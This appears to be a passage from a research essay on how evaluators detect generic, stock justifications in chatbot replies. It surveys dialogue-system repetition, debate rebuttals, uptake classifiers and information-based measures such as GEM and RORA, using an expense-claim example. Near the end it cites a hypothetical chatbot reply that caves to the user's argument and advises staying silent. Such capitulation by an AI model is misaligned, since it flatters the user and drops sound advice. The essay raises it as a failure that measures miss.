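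Canadian judges also read reasons together with the whole file, don't expect perfection, and sometimes work out an unstated step from the record. They do this partly out of respect for the legislature's choice to give the decision to someone else. An evaluator doesn't have that reason to defer to a model, and a chatbot's user often has only the reply, so reasons that a court would accept may still be too thin to help the user. The worry about paralysing the decision-maker also has less force, because a model can write another paragraph in seconds. The practical limit is how much the user is willing to read.

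Courts see only the decisions that somebody contests. Most people who receive a stock refusal never sue, so case law can't be used to estimate how common boilerplate is. Those who do sue tend to have lawyers who spell out each argument, which chatbot users rarely do. It would also be risky to build a test set by labelling the reasons in successful challenges as bad and all others as good, because courts can decide a case on other grounds. The researchers who challenged the form letters lost on appeal over jurisdiction, and the Quebec award was overturned because its sources did not exist.

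## Stock replies in dialogue and debate systems, and when they fit

Unlike courts, researchers who study dialogue systems can collect every reply a system produces and count the repeats. For about ten years they have counted repeated sentences, and more recently they have also counted repeated arguments and replies whose parts come in the same order.

### Why early systems kept replying "I don't know"

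Around 2015, several groups began training neural networks on millions of conversational exchanges to reply to any message. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". Four stock sentences, including "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of its output.

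Such systems gave stock replies partly because they were trained to estimate how probable each reply was after a given message, and then gave the most probable one they could find. Specific answers split the probability between them. When asked their name, people who answer say Robert, John or Tyler, each of which is rare, while people who dodge the question tend to use the same few words. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies, unlike interesting ones, resemble each other, so a dull reply is the most probable. It doesn't need to be common overall. "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data.

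Li and colleagues proposed to subtract the probability that a reply has without the input. If S is the message and T is a possible reply, the usual method picks the T with the highest log p(T|S), the log of the reply's probability after that message. They picked the T with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T) is the probability of the reply when the system has seen no message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 the formula is the old method. At λ = 1 it measures how much more probable the message makes the reply, and a reply that is equally probable with or without the message scores exactly zero.

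Suppose the employee from the expense-claim case writes, "My manager approved the trip budget in writing", and the system has two candidate replies. The probabilities below are invented and are far larger than those of real sentences. Logs are base 10.

| Candidate reply | Probability after this message | Probability without it | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
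| "Honesty matters at work." | 0.04 | 0.03 | −1.40 | −0.64 | 0.12 |
| "A budget limit doesn't permit an invented expense." | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The old method picks the remark about honesty, which is four times as probable as the sentence about the budget. But the employee's message barely changes the probability of that remark, while it makes the sentence about the budget a hundred times more probable. The sentence about the budget scores higher when λ is 0.5 or 1, but the remark about honesty scores higher when λ is below about 0.24, so the result depends on how heavily the designer penalises generic text. The same subtraction can also score one finished reply to one argument.

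Li and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and applied the formula only when choosing replies, although the paper's title calls it an objective function. Any fluent sentence has a fairly high p(T), so the penalty also favoured ungrammatical replies, and the researchers had to restrict it to the first few words.

They also tried a second version. By Bayes' theorem, log p(T) equals log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). Substituting this into the formula, and dropping the term that is the same for every candidate, gives

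(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new term, p(S|T), measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. Nobody could guess from "Honesty matters at work" that the employee had mentioned a budget. This version can only score complete replies, so the system must first generate a long list of candidates. If they are all dull, scoring them helps little. It also needs a second network trained to predict the message from the reply, a drawback that *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out.

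Both versions produced more varied text. In the subtitle experiments, the first version more than tripled the ratio of distinct words to total words generated. In a test on Twitter conversations, human judges preferred the second version to the ordinary system by a modest margin, though they had been instructed to favour specific replies.

Some of the new replies were specific but didn't answer the message. The candidates for "How old are you?" now included "Long", and the reply to "I'm losing my grip" was "I'm the only one in the world". A formula that rewards replies for depending on the message can score a reply highly even if it makes no sense as a response.

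### Rebuttals written before the debate

Competitive debaters often have only minutes to prepare for a topic they know little about, so they keep a stock of arguments that work for many topics. Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Argument Invention from First Principles*, give the example of the black market argument, that banning something drives it underground and makes it more dangerous. It works in debates about organ sales or pornography, but hardly in one about breastfeeding in public. They sorted such arguments into 37 classes, and 87% of the 689 debate topics they examined fitted at least one.

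In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, most of them at IBM, also prepared the replies. They asked an experienced debater to write claims that come up in many debates, each with a rebuttal, without showing her the test topics. After editing, they had 55 pairs. In one, the claim is that society must protect its weakest members, and the rebuttal is that a fair society also trusts people to look after themselves, and that vulnerability doesn't justify paternalistic policies that fail to benefit society as a whole.

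They then compared the collection with 200 recorded speeches of about four minutes each, on 50 topics. Annotators first decided which claims were relevant to each topic and which side they supported, then listened to or read the speeches and marked which of the relevant claims the speaker had made. The paper reports that speakers made 41% of the relevant claims, although the counts in its summary table come to 46%. Every speech contained at least one, and the average was 6.7. Arguments that a debating website had compiled for each topic were no more likely to appear in the speeches.

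Orbach and colleagues took 103 cases in which a speaker had made one of the claims and asked annotators whether the prepared rebuttal was plausible in the context of the speech. Most annotators judged it plausible in 87% of the cases. The clearest failures came from topics the debater hadn't foreseen. In a debate about goal-line technology in football, one claim was that the technology would lead to greater problems in the future. The prepared rebuttal was that governments have obligations to their citizens "in the here and now".

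Project Debater, IBM's system for debating people live, used a more elaborate version of this method in its public debate against champion debater Harish Natarajan. That version was based on Bilu and colleagues' classes.

A plausible reply can still be inadequate. The collection's rebuttal to the claim that a policy is good for the economy ends with the assertion that "the harms outweigh any benefits there may be to the economy". The debater wrote this before she knew what the policy was. It is a poor response by Johnson's standard because it gives no grounds for the comparison. The rebuttal about society's weakest members does give a reason, one that is relevant to the claim it answers in most debates where that claim comes up. The 87% probably includes replies of both kinds.

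Even allowing for that, the experiment shows that a reusable reply can answer a user's argument when the argument is common. Many people in the employee's position will say that the colleague has repaid the money, and the point about accurate accounts answers all of them. The Canadian Supreme Court accepts standard wording from tribunals for much the same reason. The IBM rebuttals differ from the remark about honesty because each answers a particular claim, so the system should choose a different rebuttal if the speaker makes a different claim.

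Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 replies about expense claims and finds the sentence "A budget limit doesn't permit an invented expense" in 300 of them. That sentence answers users who mentioned an approved budget, but it's a stock reason when given to users who mentioned something else. The evaluator can't tell how many of the 300 replies gave a stock reason without reading the users' messages.

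Reading a reply alongside the message still doesn't show that the reply depended on it. Orbach and colleagues tested several methods for detecting which claims a speaker had made. One ignored the speech and guessed the claims that speakers in other debates had made most often. It scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with completeness, while a method that compared the claims with the speaker's sentences scored 0.64. When the method that ignored the speech made only its most confident guesses, 83% were right, and five claims accounted for 77% of them.

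A debating system could therefore produce a fitting rebuttal most of the time using only the topic and its opponent's side, without processing anything the opponent said. Language models now interpret speeches far better than 2019 software did, so this shortcut is less necessary. But it would work just as well for a chatbot whose users tend to raise the same few arguments.

Matching replies to arguments is also hard because people rarely state their arguments outright. In *Towards Effective Rebuttal*, Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019) automatically extracted claims from a large collection of news articles and looked for them in 400 speeches on 200 topics. Speakers made 34.7% of the claims but stated only 5.6% explicitly. For example, one speaker never called compulsory voting undemocratic but insisted that "people have a right to not vote". In the IBM rebuttal collection, only 7% of the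 relevant claims were explicit. A keyword search would miss most of these arguments, and could also miss a reply that answers one in different words.

### Repeated arguments and templates in current models

The stock text of recent models is longer and more polished than "I don't know" and seems to have a different origin. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares model-written English with a matching collection of human texts. The phrase "testament to" appears 222 times per million words in the model text and 7 times in the human text. It is rare or absent in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and appears mainly after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Models from different companies share this pattern, perhaps because developers train new models on the output of older ones.

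*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar overlap in longer passages. Among 50 replies from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, the most similar often came from different models. An evaluator who compares a reply only with others from the same model will therefore miss some of the repetition.

Models' answers share reasons as well as phrases. Shared phrases would be fairly harmless if the reasons differed. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with five leading models' answers to the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility, but only two of the nine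 human writers did.

The comparison somewhat favors the human writers. The newspaper invited them presumably in part because they disagreed, while the models received only the question. When the researchers asked for varied essays, the models produced more arguments, but a typical model still covered only about half of those the human writers made.

The results for supporting reasons are closer to the problem of generic justification. In 16 debates where people and models had argued for the same conclusion, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Kim and colleagues then described a writer's main argument, background and tone to a model and asked it to write as that person. When they changed the writer, the share of unique points rose only to 18.4%, so most of the reasons stayed the same for people with different backgrounds. Because these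 writers shared a main argument, the result doesn't show what a model would do if the argument changed.

The models' points were also vaguer. Human writers recommended physically separated bicycle lanes or complex passwords, while the models tended to propose things like "a continuum of support" for mothers. The study explicitly measures variety rather than quality, and an argument may be common because it is good. Six automatic evaluators, including some trained on human preferences, all tended to favour essays with common arguments. This is more worrying, because a developer who uses such evaluators to choose or train a model could make its reasons more generic without noticing.

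Replies can also share a template without sharing arguments. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked for emotional support on Reddit. They labelled each passage by its function, such as paraphrasing, reassuring or advising, and looked for recurring sequences. The template they found opens with an optional expression of sympathy, continues with paraphrase and reassurance, and then alternates between advice and encouragement.

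The template matched 83% to 90% of the replies by three models, but only 40% of those by hired writers with a background in psychology. On a new set of 1,000 posts, it matched 60% to 83% of the replies by three newer models and 6% of comments by Reddit users. Part of the gap in the second test comes from using Reddit comments as the comparison. About two thirds of the commenters told a story of their own, which the template has no place for and a chatbot can't honestly tell.

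The template also includes a paraphrase of what the user said, which appeared in at least 95% of each model's replies in both experiments. A reply can therefore mention everything the user described and still follow the standard pattern. One reply to a person who had hurt themselves in a rage over a video game described the problem accurately, then recommended time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, supportive friends and professional help. Most of this advice would suit many other problems. People still rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones.

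Language models generally seem to echo the user. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares sixteen models with people replying at the same point in a conversation, and finds that every model's replies were closer than the human replies to the previous turn in both wording and meaning. A reply that overlaps heavily with the user's message may therefore only be restating it.

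A model can still answer the user when it follows a template. After the paraphrase, it can give a stock tip or a reason that settles the user's point, and both replies would receive the same label. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of stock phrases in recent models, therefore recommends checking whether generic reassurance addresses the specifics of what the user disclosed.

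### Similar arguments that are not repetition

Debates between models let researchers study repetition when each speaker has something to answer. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debate 71 topics in six languages. Another model split each speech into separate claims. Software then scored how close in meaning each claim was to the nearest earlier claim in the same debate, with a maximum score of 1.

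Chinese debates averaged 0.708 and English ones 0.662. Only Chinese scored higher than English with all three measuring tools. But when Lai translated a sample of the Chinese debates into English and measured them again, a gap of 0.047 shrank to 0.009. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the wording or from how the software represents Chinese, rather than from the arguments.

Lai then asked a model to classify the later claim in 200 pairs from the most similar tenth. It classed only 28.5% as redundant restatements, with 35% as rebuttals and 36.5% as refinements. Rebuttals can score as highly similar because they usually reuse the terms of the argument they rebut. For example, "Your manager approved only the budget" is nearly identical to "Your manager approved the budget", but it is a reply to it. Although Lai checked just 20 of these labels by hand, human annotators who judged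 a separate set of pairs also agreed only weakly with the similarity scores.

The same data suggest that plain restatement may be equally common in Chinese and English. Chinese claims fell into the most similar tenth more often, at 13.7% against 6.3%, but the model classed 17% of the similar Chinese pairs as redundant, compared with 40% of the English pairs. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.3% of all claims in Chinese and 2.5% in English. Lai, extrapolating from the human labels, still estimates that substantive repetition is about five percentage points higher in Chinese, although the labels alone show no clear difference.

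In another experiment, Lai told the models to add something new at every turn. Similarity fell by almost the same amount in English and Chinese. A separate model graded the debates out of ten for how well the speakers addressed the other side. The average score rose by 0.70 points in English but by only 0.10 in Chinese, which could be chance. The Chinese debates therefore became less repetitive, but the scores don't clearly show that the speakers responded to each other any better, though the grader may treat the two languages differently.

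## Measuring how far a reply depends on the argument

Counting repeats across thousands of replies can show that a model relies on stock text, but an evaluator often has to judge a single reply to one user. For this, researchers have measured dependence, which is how much a reply's content varies with the argument it answers, so a stock reply should score low. These measures come from research on school lessons, peer review and question answering, and need some adapting to score replies to a user's arguments.

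### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is the fraction of the user's words that reappear in the reply. A program first removes punctuation and common function words such as "the" and "this", then reduces the remaining words to their stems so that "approved" and "approval" count as the same word.

Suppose the employee wrote, "My colleague repaid the money the same day, my manager approved the trip budget in writing, and the company fired the last person reported for this." Fourteen words remain after the clean-up. The stock reply contains two of them ("colleague" and "report"), or 14%. The answering reply contains seven, or 50%. The listing reply contains thirteen, or 93%, missing only "fired" because it uses "dismissed" instead.

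Word overlap therefore identifies the stock reply but scores the listing reply higher than the one that answers the employee. The answering reply scores lower for writing "within hours" instead of "the same day". The program only checks which of the user's words appear somewhere in the reply, so padding never lowers the score, and a reply that included the user's whole message would score 100%.

### Telling the true reply from random ones

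In *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (2021), Demszky, Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that would also recognise replies worded differently from the remark they respond to. Uptake means building on what the other speaker said, for example by answering, reformulating or questioning it. They selected 2,246 exchanges, each a student's remark and the teacher's reply, from transcripts of maths lessons by 317 teachers in New England primary schools. They left out remarks of fewer than five words because these offer little to build on.

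Three expert raters labelled each exchange low, mid or high, according to how well the teacher showed that they were following what the student was trying to say. One student explained a subtraction by saying that you take away 10. The teacher asked, "Why did we take away 10?", and the raters labelled this high. They labelled "You got it. That's a good thought" mid, and they gave a low label when a teacher just called on the next student. Uptake is broader than answering, since the teacher who asked about taking away 10 gave no reason for or against anything.

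The raters agreed only moderately, although they were experienced and had trained for the task. On average, a rater's labels had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the mean of the other two raters' labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

To score exchanges automatically, Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true replies from replies picked at random from other exchanges. Given a remark s and a reply t, it estimates the probability f(t, s) that t followed s. A reply that can't be told from a random one shows no sign of the remark. They used a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained it on 259,000 exchanges from classrooms, online tutoring and telephone calls.

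The score comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let P be the distribution of replies to the remark s, Q the distribution of replies in general, and M the equal mixture (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD = ½ E_P[log(P/M)] + ½ E_Q[log(Q/M)]

where E_P and E_Q are averages over replies drawn from P and Q. A perfect classifier that sees true and random replies equally often gives f = P/(P + Q). So P/M equals 2f, and Q/M equals 2(1 − f). Substituting these and taking out the 2s gives

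JSD = log 2 + ½[E_P log f + E_Q log(1 − f)]

To score a single reply t, one replaces the average over true replies with the value for t:

score(t, s) = log 2 + ½[log f(t, s) + E log(1 − f(T′, s))]

Here T′ is a randomly drawn reply, and E is the average over such replies. The paper prints a minus sign before the ½, which appears to be a mistake. With the minus sign, a classifier that only guessed would produce a score of 2 log 2 instead of 0, and the score would fall as the classifier improved. The results are probably unaffected, because the researchers used f(t, s) itself to score replies.

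If the classifier gives 0.5 to every reply, it can't tell true replies from random ones, and the score is log 2 + ½(log 0.5 + log 0.5) = 0. If it gives 0.95 to the true reply and 0.1 to each random one, the score is 0.693 + ½(−0.051 − 0.105), or about 0.61. The highest possible score is log 2, about 0.69.

The part of the formula about random replies is the same for every reply to a given remark, so the ranking of those replies depends only on f(t, s). This is a good reason to use f(t, s) directly. The formula's score can also mislead. If the classifier gives 0.1 to random replies and 0.5 to the one being scored, that reply gets 0.29, even though 0.5 doesn't indicate whether it belongs. For a perfect classifier, the log of f/(1 − f) equals the value given by Li and colleagues' formula at λ = 1.

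### Why repetition scores so well

The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.540 with the raters' labels, compared with 0.523 for plain word overlap. More elaborate methods that compare the meaning of whole sentences did worse, with Sentence-BERT reaching only 0.390.

The paper reports a statistically significant gap between the classifier (0.540) and word overlap (0.523). But its test treats 1,000 resamplings of the same data as separate observations, which can make even a tiny gap look significant. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.505 to 0.574 for the classifier and 0.488 to 0.559 for word overlap, mostly coincide.

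So counting repeated words matches the experts' judgement nearly as well as a trained classifier does, and a reply can get most of its uptake score by restating what the user said. This may be because the experts value repetition for its own sake, or because teachers who build on a remark usually repeat part of it. The correlations fit both explanations, so an evaluator can't tell from a high score whether a reply does more than repeat the user.

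Two measures with similar average performance can be accurate on different exchanges. Demszky and colleagues examined 67 exchanges where either the classifier or word overlap came much closer than the other to the raters' scores. Requests to elaborate, such as "What does it mean?", were significantly more common where the classifier did better. In telephone conversations, the classifier also scored answers and reformulations higher than word overlap did.

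Both measures failed on an exchange in which a student told the teacher, "You put a one instead of a two." The teacher agreed, thanked the student and corrected the number. This failure is worrying for testing justifications because the teacher made the correction in response to a valid point.

The researchers also compared the uptake scores with independent ratings of teaching. The figures below show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the uptake score rises by one standard deviation.

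| Setting | Rating | Classifier | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom lessons | Quality of maths instruction | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Simulated lessons for trainee teachers | Quality of feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Written one-to-one tutoring | Student satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008 |

All the links are weak, and the one between word overlap and satisfaction in written tutoring could be due to chance. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating a remark aloud helps a whole class hear it, while a student in a written chat already knows what they wrote. A chatbot conversation resembles the tutoring sessions, so restating the user's argument probably raises the score more than it helps the user.

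### What happens when people try to raise their uptake

In several randomised trials, researchers have given teachers automatic feedback on how they respond to students. Demszky, Liu and Hill (2023), in *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?*, found that feedback raised uptake of students' ideas by 13% among 1,136 instructors in an online computer science course. Demszky and Liu (2023), in *M-Powering Teachers*, found a 10% rise among 414 mentors of secondary school students. The mentors also talked 5% less, and their students reported a better experience.

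The effect was narrower in ordinary classrooms. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 224 maths and science teachers in Utah. The teachers asked 20% more questions that probed students' thinking, but the other measured features of their teaching did not change.

In the latest trial, *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026) studied 1,030 volunteers who taught small groups online for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Feedback raised the tutors' uptake by 9% and the number of times learners explained their reasoning by 15%. The increase in reasoning may not have come from better uptake, because some of the feedback encouraged tutors to ask learners for their reasoning. The tutors still did over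 90% of the talking, and neither practice test results nor learners' ratings improved over four weeks.

### Other ways of scoring uptake

Some recent studies define uptake in ways that would be easier to apply to chatbots, but their definitions are fairly lenient. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) separates repetition from uptake. One label records whether a doctor begins by echoing the patient, as in "This neck stiffness...", and another records whether the next speaker takes up an answer. But acknowledging the answer is enough for the second label, so a reply of "I see" might qualify.

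*DuplexAct* (2026), a test of voice assistants, includes a case where the user pauses and then keeps talking. A model grader checks whether the response is relevant and uses at least some of what the user added. The listing reply passes by that standard, and so does a reply that addresses the trip budget but ignores the dismissal.

In group discussions of chess puzzles, *DeliChess* (2026) counts a suggestion as taken up if someone else evaluates, criticises or reasons about anything within the next three turns. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the suggestion prompted the response.

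### Subtracting what anyone could have written

Another way to handle restatement is to estimate how much of a text someone could have written from superficial information, and to give no credit for that part. The problem is familiar in peer review, where someone who has read only a paper's abstract can still write a fluent review.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, propose a measure called GEM. It is based on mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. If a review x contains real observations about a paper, reading x should make it easier to predict what a second reviewer wrote about the same paper. With y as the second review,

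GEM(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

One model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that shared habits of phrasing don't affect the result. A language model then calculates both terms by predicting y word by word, once with x in the prompt and once without it.

Even so, two reviews of a paper about bees will both mention bees. A variant called GEM-S therefore supplies a synopsis z, such as the abstract, in both terms:

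GEM-S(x, y | z) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | z)

Suppose the model assigns the second review a log probability of −100 with no context and −91 given x. GEM is then 9. If the log probability is −92 given the abstract alone and −90 given both the abstract and x, GEM-S is only 2, because most of the information x provides about the second review is already in the abstract.

The researchers first tested the measures on students' reviews of 30 project proposals, which an instructor had graded. GEM had a correlation of 0.431 with the grades and GEM-S 0.479. GPT-4o, used as a grader, did slightly better at 0.537. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of the words a review shares with other reviews, had a correlation of −0.244.

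They then altered reviews of 300 conference papers to see which scores would move. The changes below are in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add the same empty sentences to every review | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

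The model grader gave slightly higher scores for padding and also gave a higher score to a review made up by a writer who had never seen the paper. GEM-S penalised the made-up review most heavily, as expected of a measure that gives no credit for information in the abstract.

Xu and colleagues also had language models review the papers, and several of the larger models outscored the human reviewers. When the researchers added the strengths and weaknesses stated in the papers themselves to the synopsis, the human reviewers scored highest. The researchers think the models had been repeating points from the papers, which human reviewers tend to leave out. A model that repeats the employee's arguments would gain in the same way unless the evaluator includes those arguments in the synopsis.

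To apply GEM-S to the expense claim, an evaluator would need a second, independent reply to the employee. If the synopsis is only "Should I report a false expense claim?", the listing reply scores well because its list of facts helps predict what the second adviser discusses. If the synopsis is the employee's whole message, the list doesn't improve that prediction.

Weaknesses in the second reply also affect the GEM-S score. A good answer that the second adviser didn't think of earns little credit. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, it might unfairly score highest. This is a serious problem for chatbots because they share so many of their reasons, so a person should write the second reply.

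### Newer measures of shared information

GEM needs a language model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes TVD-MI, a measure that needs only yes-or-no answers. A language model judges whether the candidate and its matching reference are about the same item, and whether the candidate and an unrelated reference are. TVD-MI subtracts the second answer from the first, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. When the researchers rewrote texts to mislead evaluators, TVD-MI still scored above 0.70 at telling faithful texts from problematic ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary model graders scored between 0.54 and 0.67.

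Three of GEM's creators later worked on *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compares these measures with model graders across peer review, summaries and question answering. The paper also introduces a measure that works on single statements. It splits the reference into separate claims and has a model check whether the candidate supports each one. It then subtracts the support the candidate gives to claims from an unrelated reference. A generic sentence tends to support both sets of claims, so its support cancels out.

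Thirty-seven tests made a text worse, so its score should have fallen. Another 30 rewrote or padded the text without adding information, so the score should not have risen.

| Measure | Failures when the text got worse (of 37) | Failures when the text was rewritten or padded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level measure | 3 | 0 |
| Four model graders | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

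Zero failures in the last column isn't strong evidence that a measure is robust. Random scores would usually pass too, because padding wouldn't raise them. TVD-MI's 15 failures suggest that its scores often don't respond to changes in the text. There is stronger evidence that the statement-level measure is robust, because its scores also changed when the text got worse.

The model graders still agreed with human ratings more closely than the statement-level measure did. On one set of student reviews, the best grader had a correlation of 0.539 with those ratings, while the statement-level measure had 0.201. It is unclear how much this should count against the statement-level measure, since people may also reward polish. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 automated measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites that kept the meaning of the original review, and many of the scores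 changed with the wording.

### Comparing a reason with an empty one

The measures above need a second text on the same case. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead compares a rationale with a vacuous one, which only restates the input and the answer. In one example, the question is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the answer is a refrigerator. The vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A real rationale would add a reason, for instance that cold slows decay.

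For an answer y, a rationale r and a vacuous rationale b,

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

where g and g′ are language models trained to name the answer. The first sees both rationales and the second sees only the vacuous one. A positive score means that r adds information in favour of the answer, and a score of zero means that it adds nothing. A negative score means that r points away from the answer.

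On 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges. Two older measures, which only check whether a rationale helps a model guess the answer, put two of the sources in the wrong order and gave vacuous rationales high scores. REV also gave low scores to rationales that followed a template. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most human-written rationales just filled in a pattern such as "A implies B", and the average score was 0.08, compared with 0.79 for human-written rationales on the commonsense questions.

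A good REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. On commonsense questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, but GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found a more basic problem, which is that the vacuous rationale already contains the answer. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the vacuous rationale states that he could, g′ can predict "true" from that statement alone. The real rationale can then add almost nothing.

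Their own measure, RORA, compares the rationale with the question alone. To stop a rationale from scoring well just by stating the answer, they first train a small, simple model to guess the answer from the rationale, and note which words it relies on. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, they train the evaluator on all the versions together and penalise it for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is

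RORA = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

where x is the question, and the first probability comes from the evaluator that has learned to ignore the giveaway words. The researchers tested both measures on true-or-false questions.

| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus a sentence stating the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous rationale | −0.005 | 0.043 |
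| Only a sentence stating the answer | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV gave its highest score to a rationale that contained no reason. Adding a redundant sentence to the human-written facts also raised their REV score considerably but barely changed their RORA score. People rated how much new information each of a set of model-written rationales supplied, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with RORA and 0.03 with REV. REV did much better on questions with five possible answers, so the flaw matters most when there are few possible answers.

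Deleting the words that name the verdict isn't enough to hide it. *READER* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its decision. After the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the explanations, a classifier still recovered the decision 99.8% of the time.

Other recent work still has some of the problems that REV and RORA were designed to solve. *Chart-RVR* (2025) scores explanations of charts by how much they raise the probability of the correct answer, so an explanation can score higher by stating that answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if GPT-4o finds any information in it beyond the restated answer, so a remark that honesty is the foundation of a healthy workplace would count.

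Padding may also be a problem. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) measures how much usable information rationales contain in seven datasets, and finds that this amount correlates with their average length (0.895). The comparison covers only seven tasks, some of which may need longer explanations, so it doesn't show that padding a given rationale would raise its score. An evaluator should still check for that before trusting such a measure.

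### Scoring the three replies

The table gives the expected results of the main measures for the three replies about the expense claim. Only the word-overlap figures come from an actual count.

| Measure | Stock reply | Listing reply | Answering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 14% | 93% | 50% |
| Uptake classifier | low, if the random replies are also about expense claims | high | high |
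| GEM-S, with the employee's whole message as synopsis | low | low | high, if the second adviser gives similar reasons |
| REV | near zero | near zero | near zero |
| RORA | above zero | above zero | unclear |

The uptake classifier's results depend heavily on the choice of random replies. If they come from conversations about recipes and holidays, the classifier will easily match the stock reply to the employee's question, because the stock reply mentions colleagues and reporting. The stock reply will look generic only when compared with replies that other people received about false expense claims. Similarly, the statement-level measure cancels out a remark about honesty only if the unrelated reference also concerns conduct at work.

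REV can't distinguish between the replies because there are only two verdicts, and the vacuous rationale ("You should report your colleague, who repaid the money the same day...") already states one of them. RORA avoids this problem but measures support for the verdict, so the stock reply gets some credit for its point about everyone following the same rules. The answering reply includes the concession that dismissal would be out of proportion, which makes the verdict harder to predict, so RORA may give the reply a lower score for weighing the employee's arguments honestly.

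RORA might still detect stock reasons in another way. If "honesty" appears in nearly every reply that recommends reporting, the small model could flag the word as giving away the verdict, and the evaluator would learn to ignore it. This would work only if the verdicts varied, because the small model can't learn which words predict the verdict if every reply recommends reporting.

Most of these measures would miss some failures. The sentence "The fact that your manager approved the claim does not make it right" misstates the employee's argument. Correcting "claim" to "budget" would raise its word overlap only from 14% to 21%, and the uptake classifier would probably give both versions similar scores. Capitulation is even harder to catch. "You're right, they fired the last person, so it would be better to say nothing" depends heavily on what the employee wrote, so it should get a high uptake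 score. GEM-S would probably give it a lower score only if the second adviser had kept the original verdict.

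## Experiments that swap or edit the user's argument

Experiments can show what the model would have written if the user had argued differently, which a score calculated from one finished reply can't. In a swap test, the evaluator pairs a reply with a different case or argument and checks whether it fits just as well. In an edit test, the evaluator changes one argument in the prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the stated reasons change as they should.

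### Pairing feedback with the wrong paper

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a large swap test on peer review. They had GPT-4 write feedback on scientific papers and compared it with human referees' reviews, using 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature* family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

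To make the comparison, GPT-4 listed the criticisms in each piece of feedback. It then matched criticisms across the lists and rated the similarity of each match from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only matches rated 7 or higher, because GPT-4 had matched criticisms too leniently. The overlap is the share of GPT-4's criticisms that a given human reviewer also made.

A high overlap between GPT-4's comments and human reviews doesn't rule out generic feedback. If GPT-4's comments on every paper recommended testing on more data, and most reviewers asked for the same thing, the two would overlap even if the comments weren't based on the paper. To test for this, Liang and colleagues paired GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of another, which they chose at random from the same journal and broad field (such as biological sciences) or from the same year of the conference. They reasoned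 that if the feedback was mostly generic, the overlap would hardly fall.

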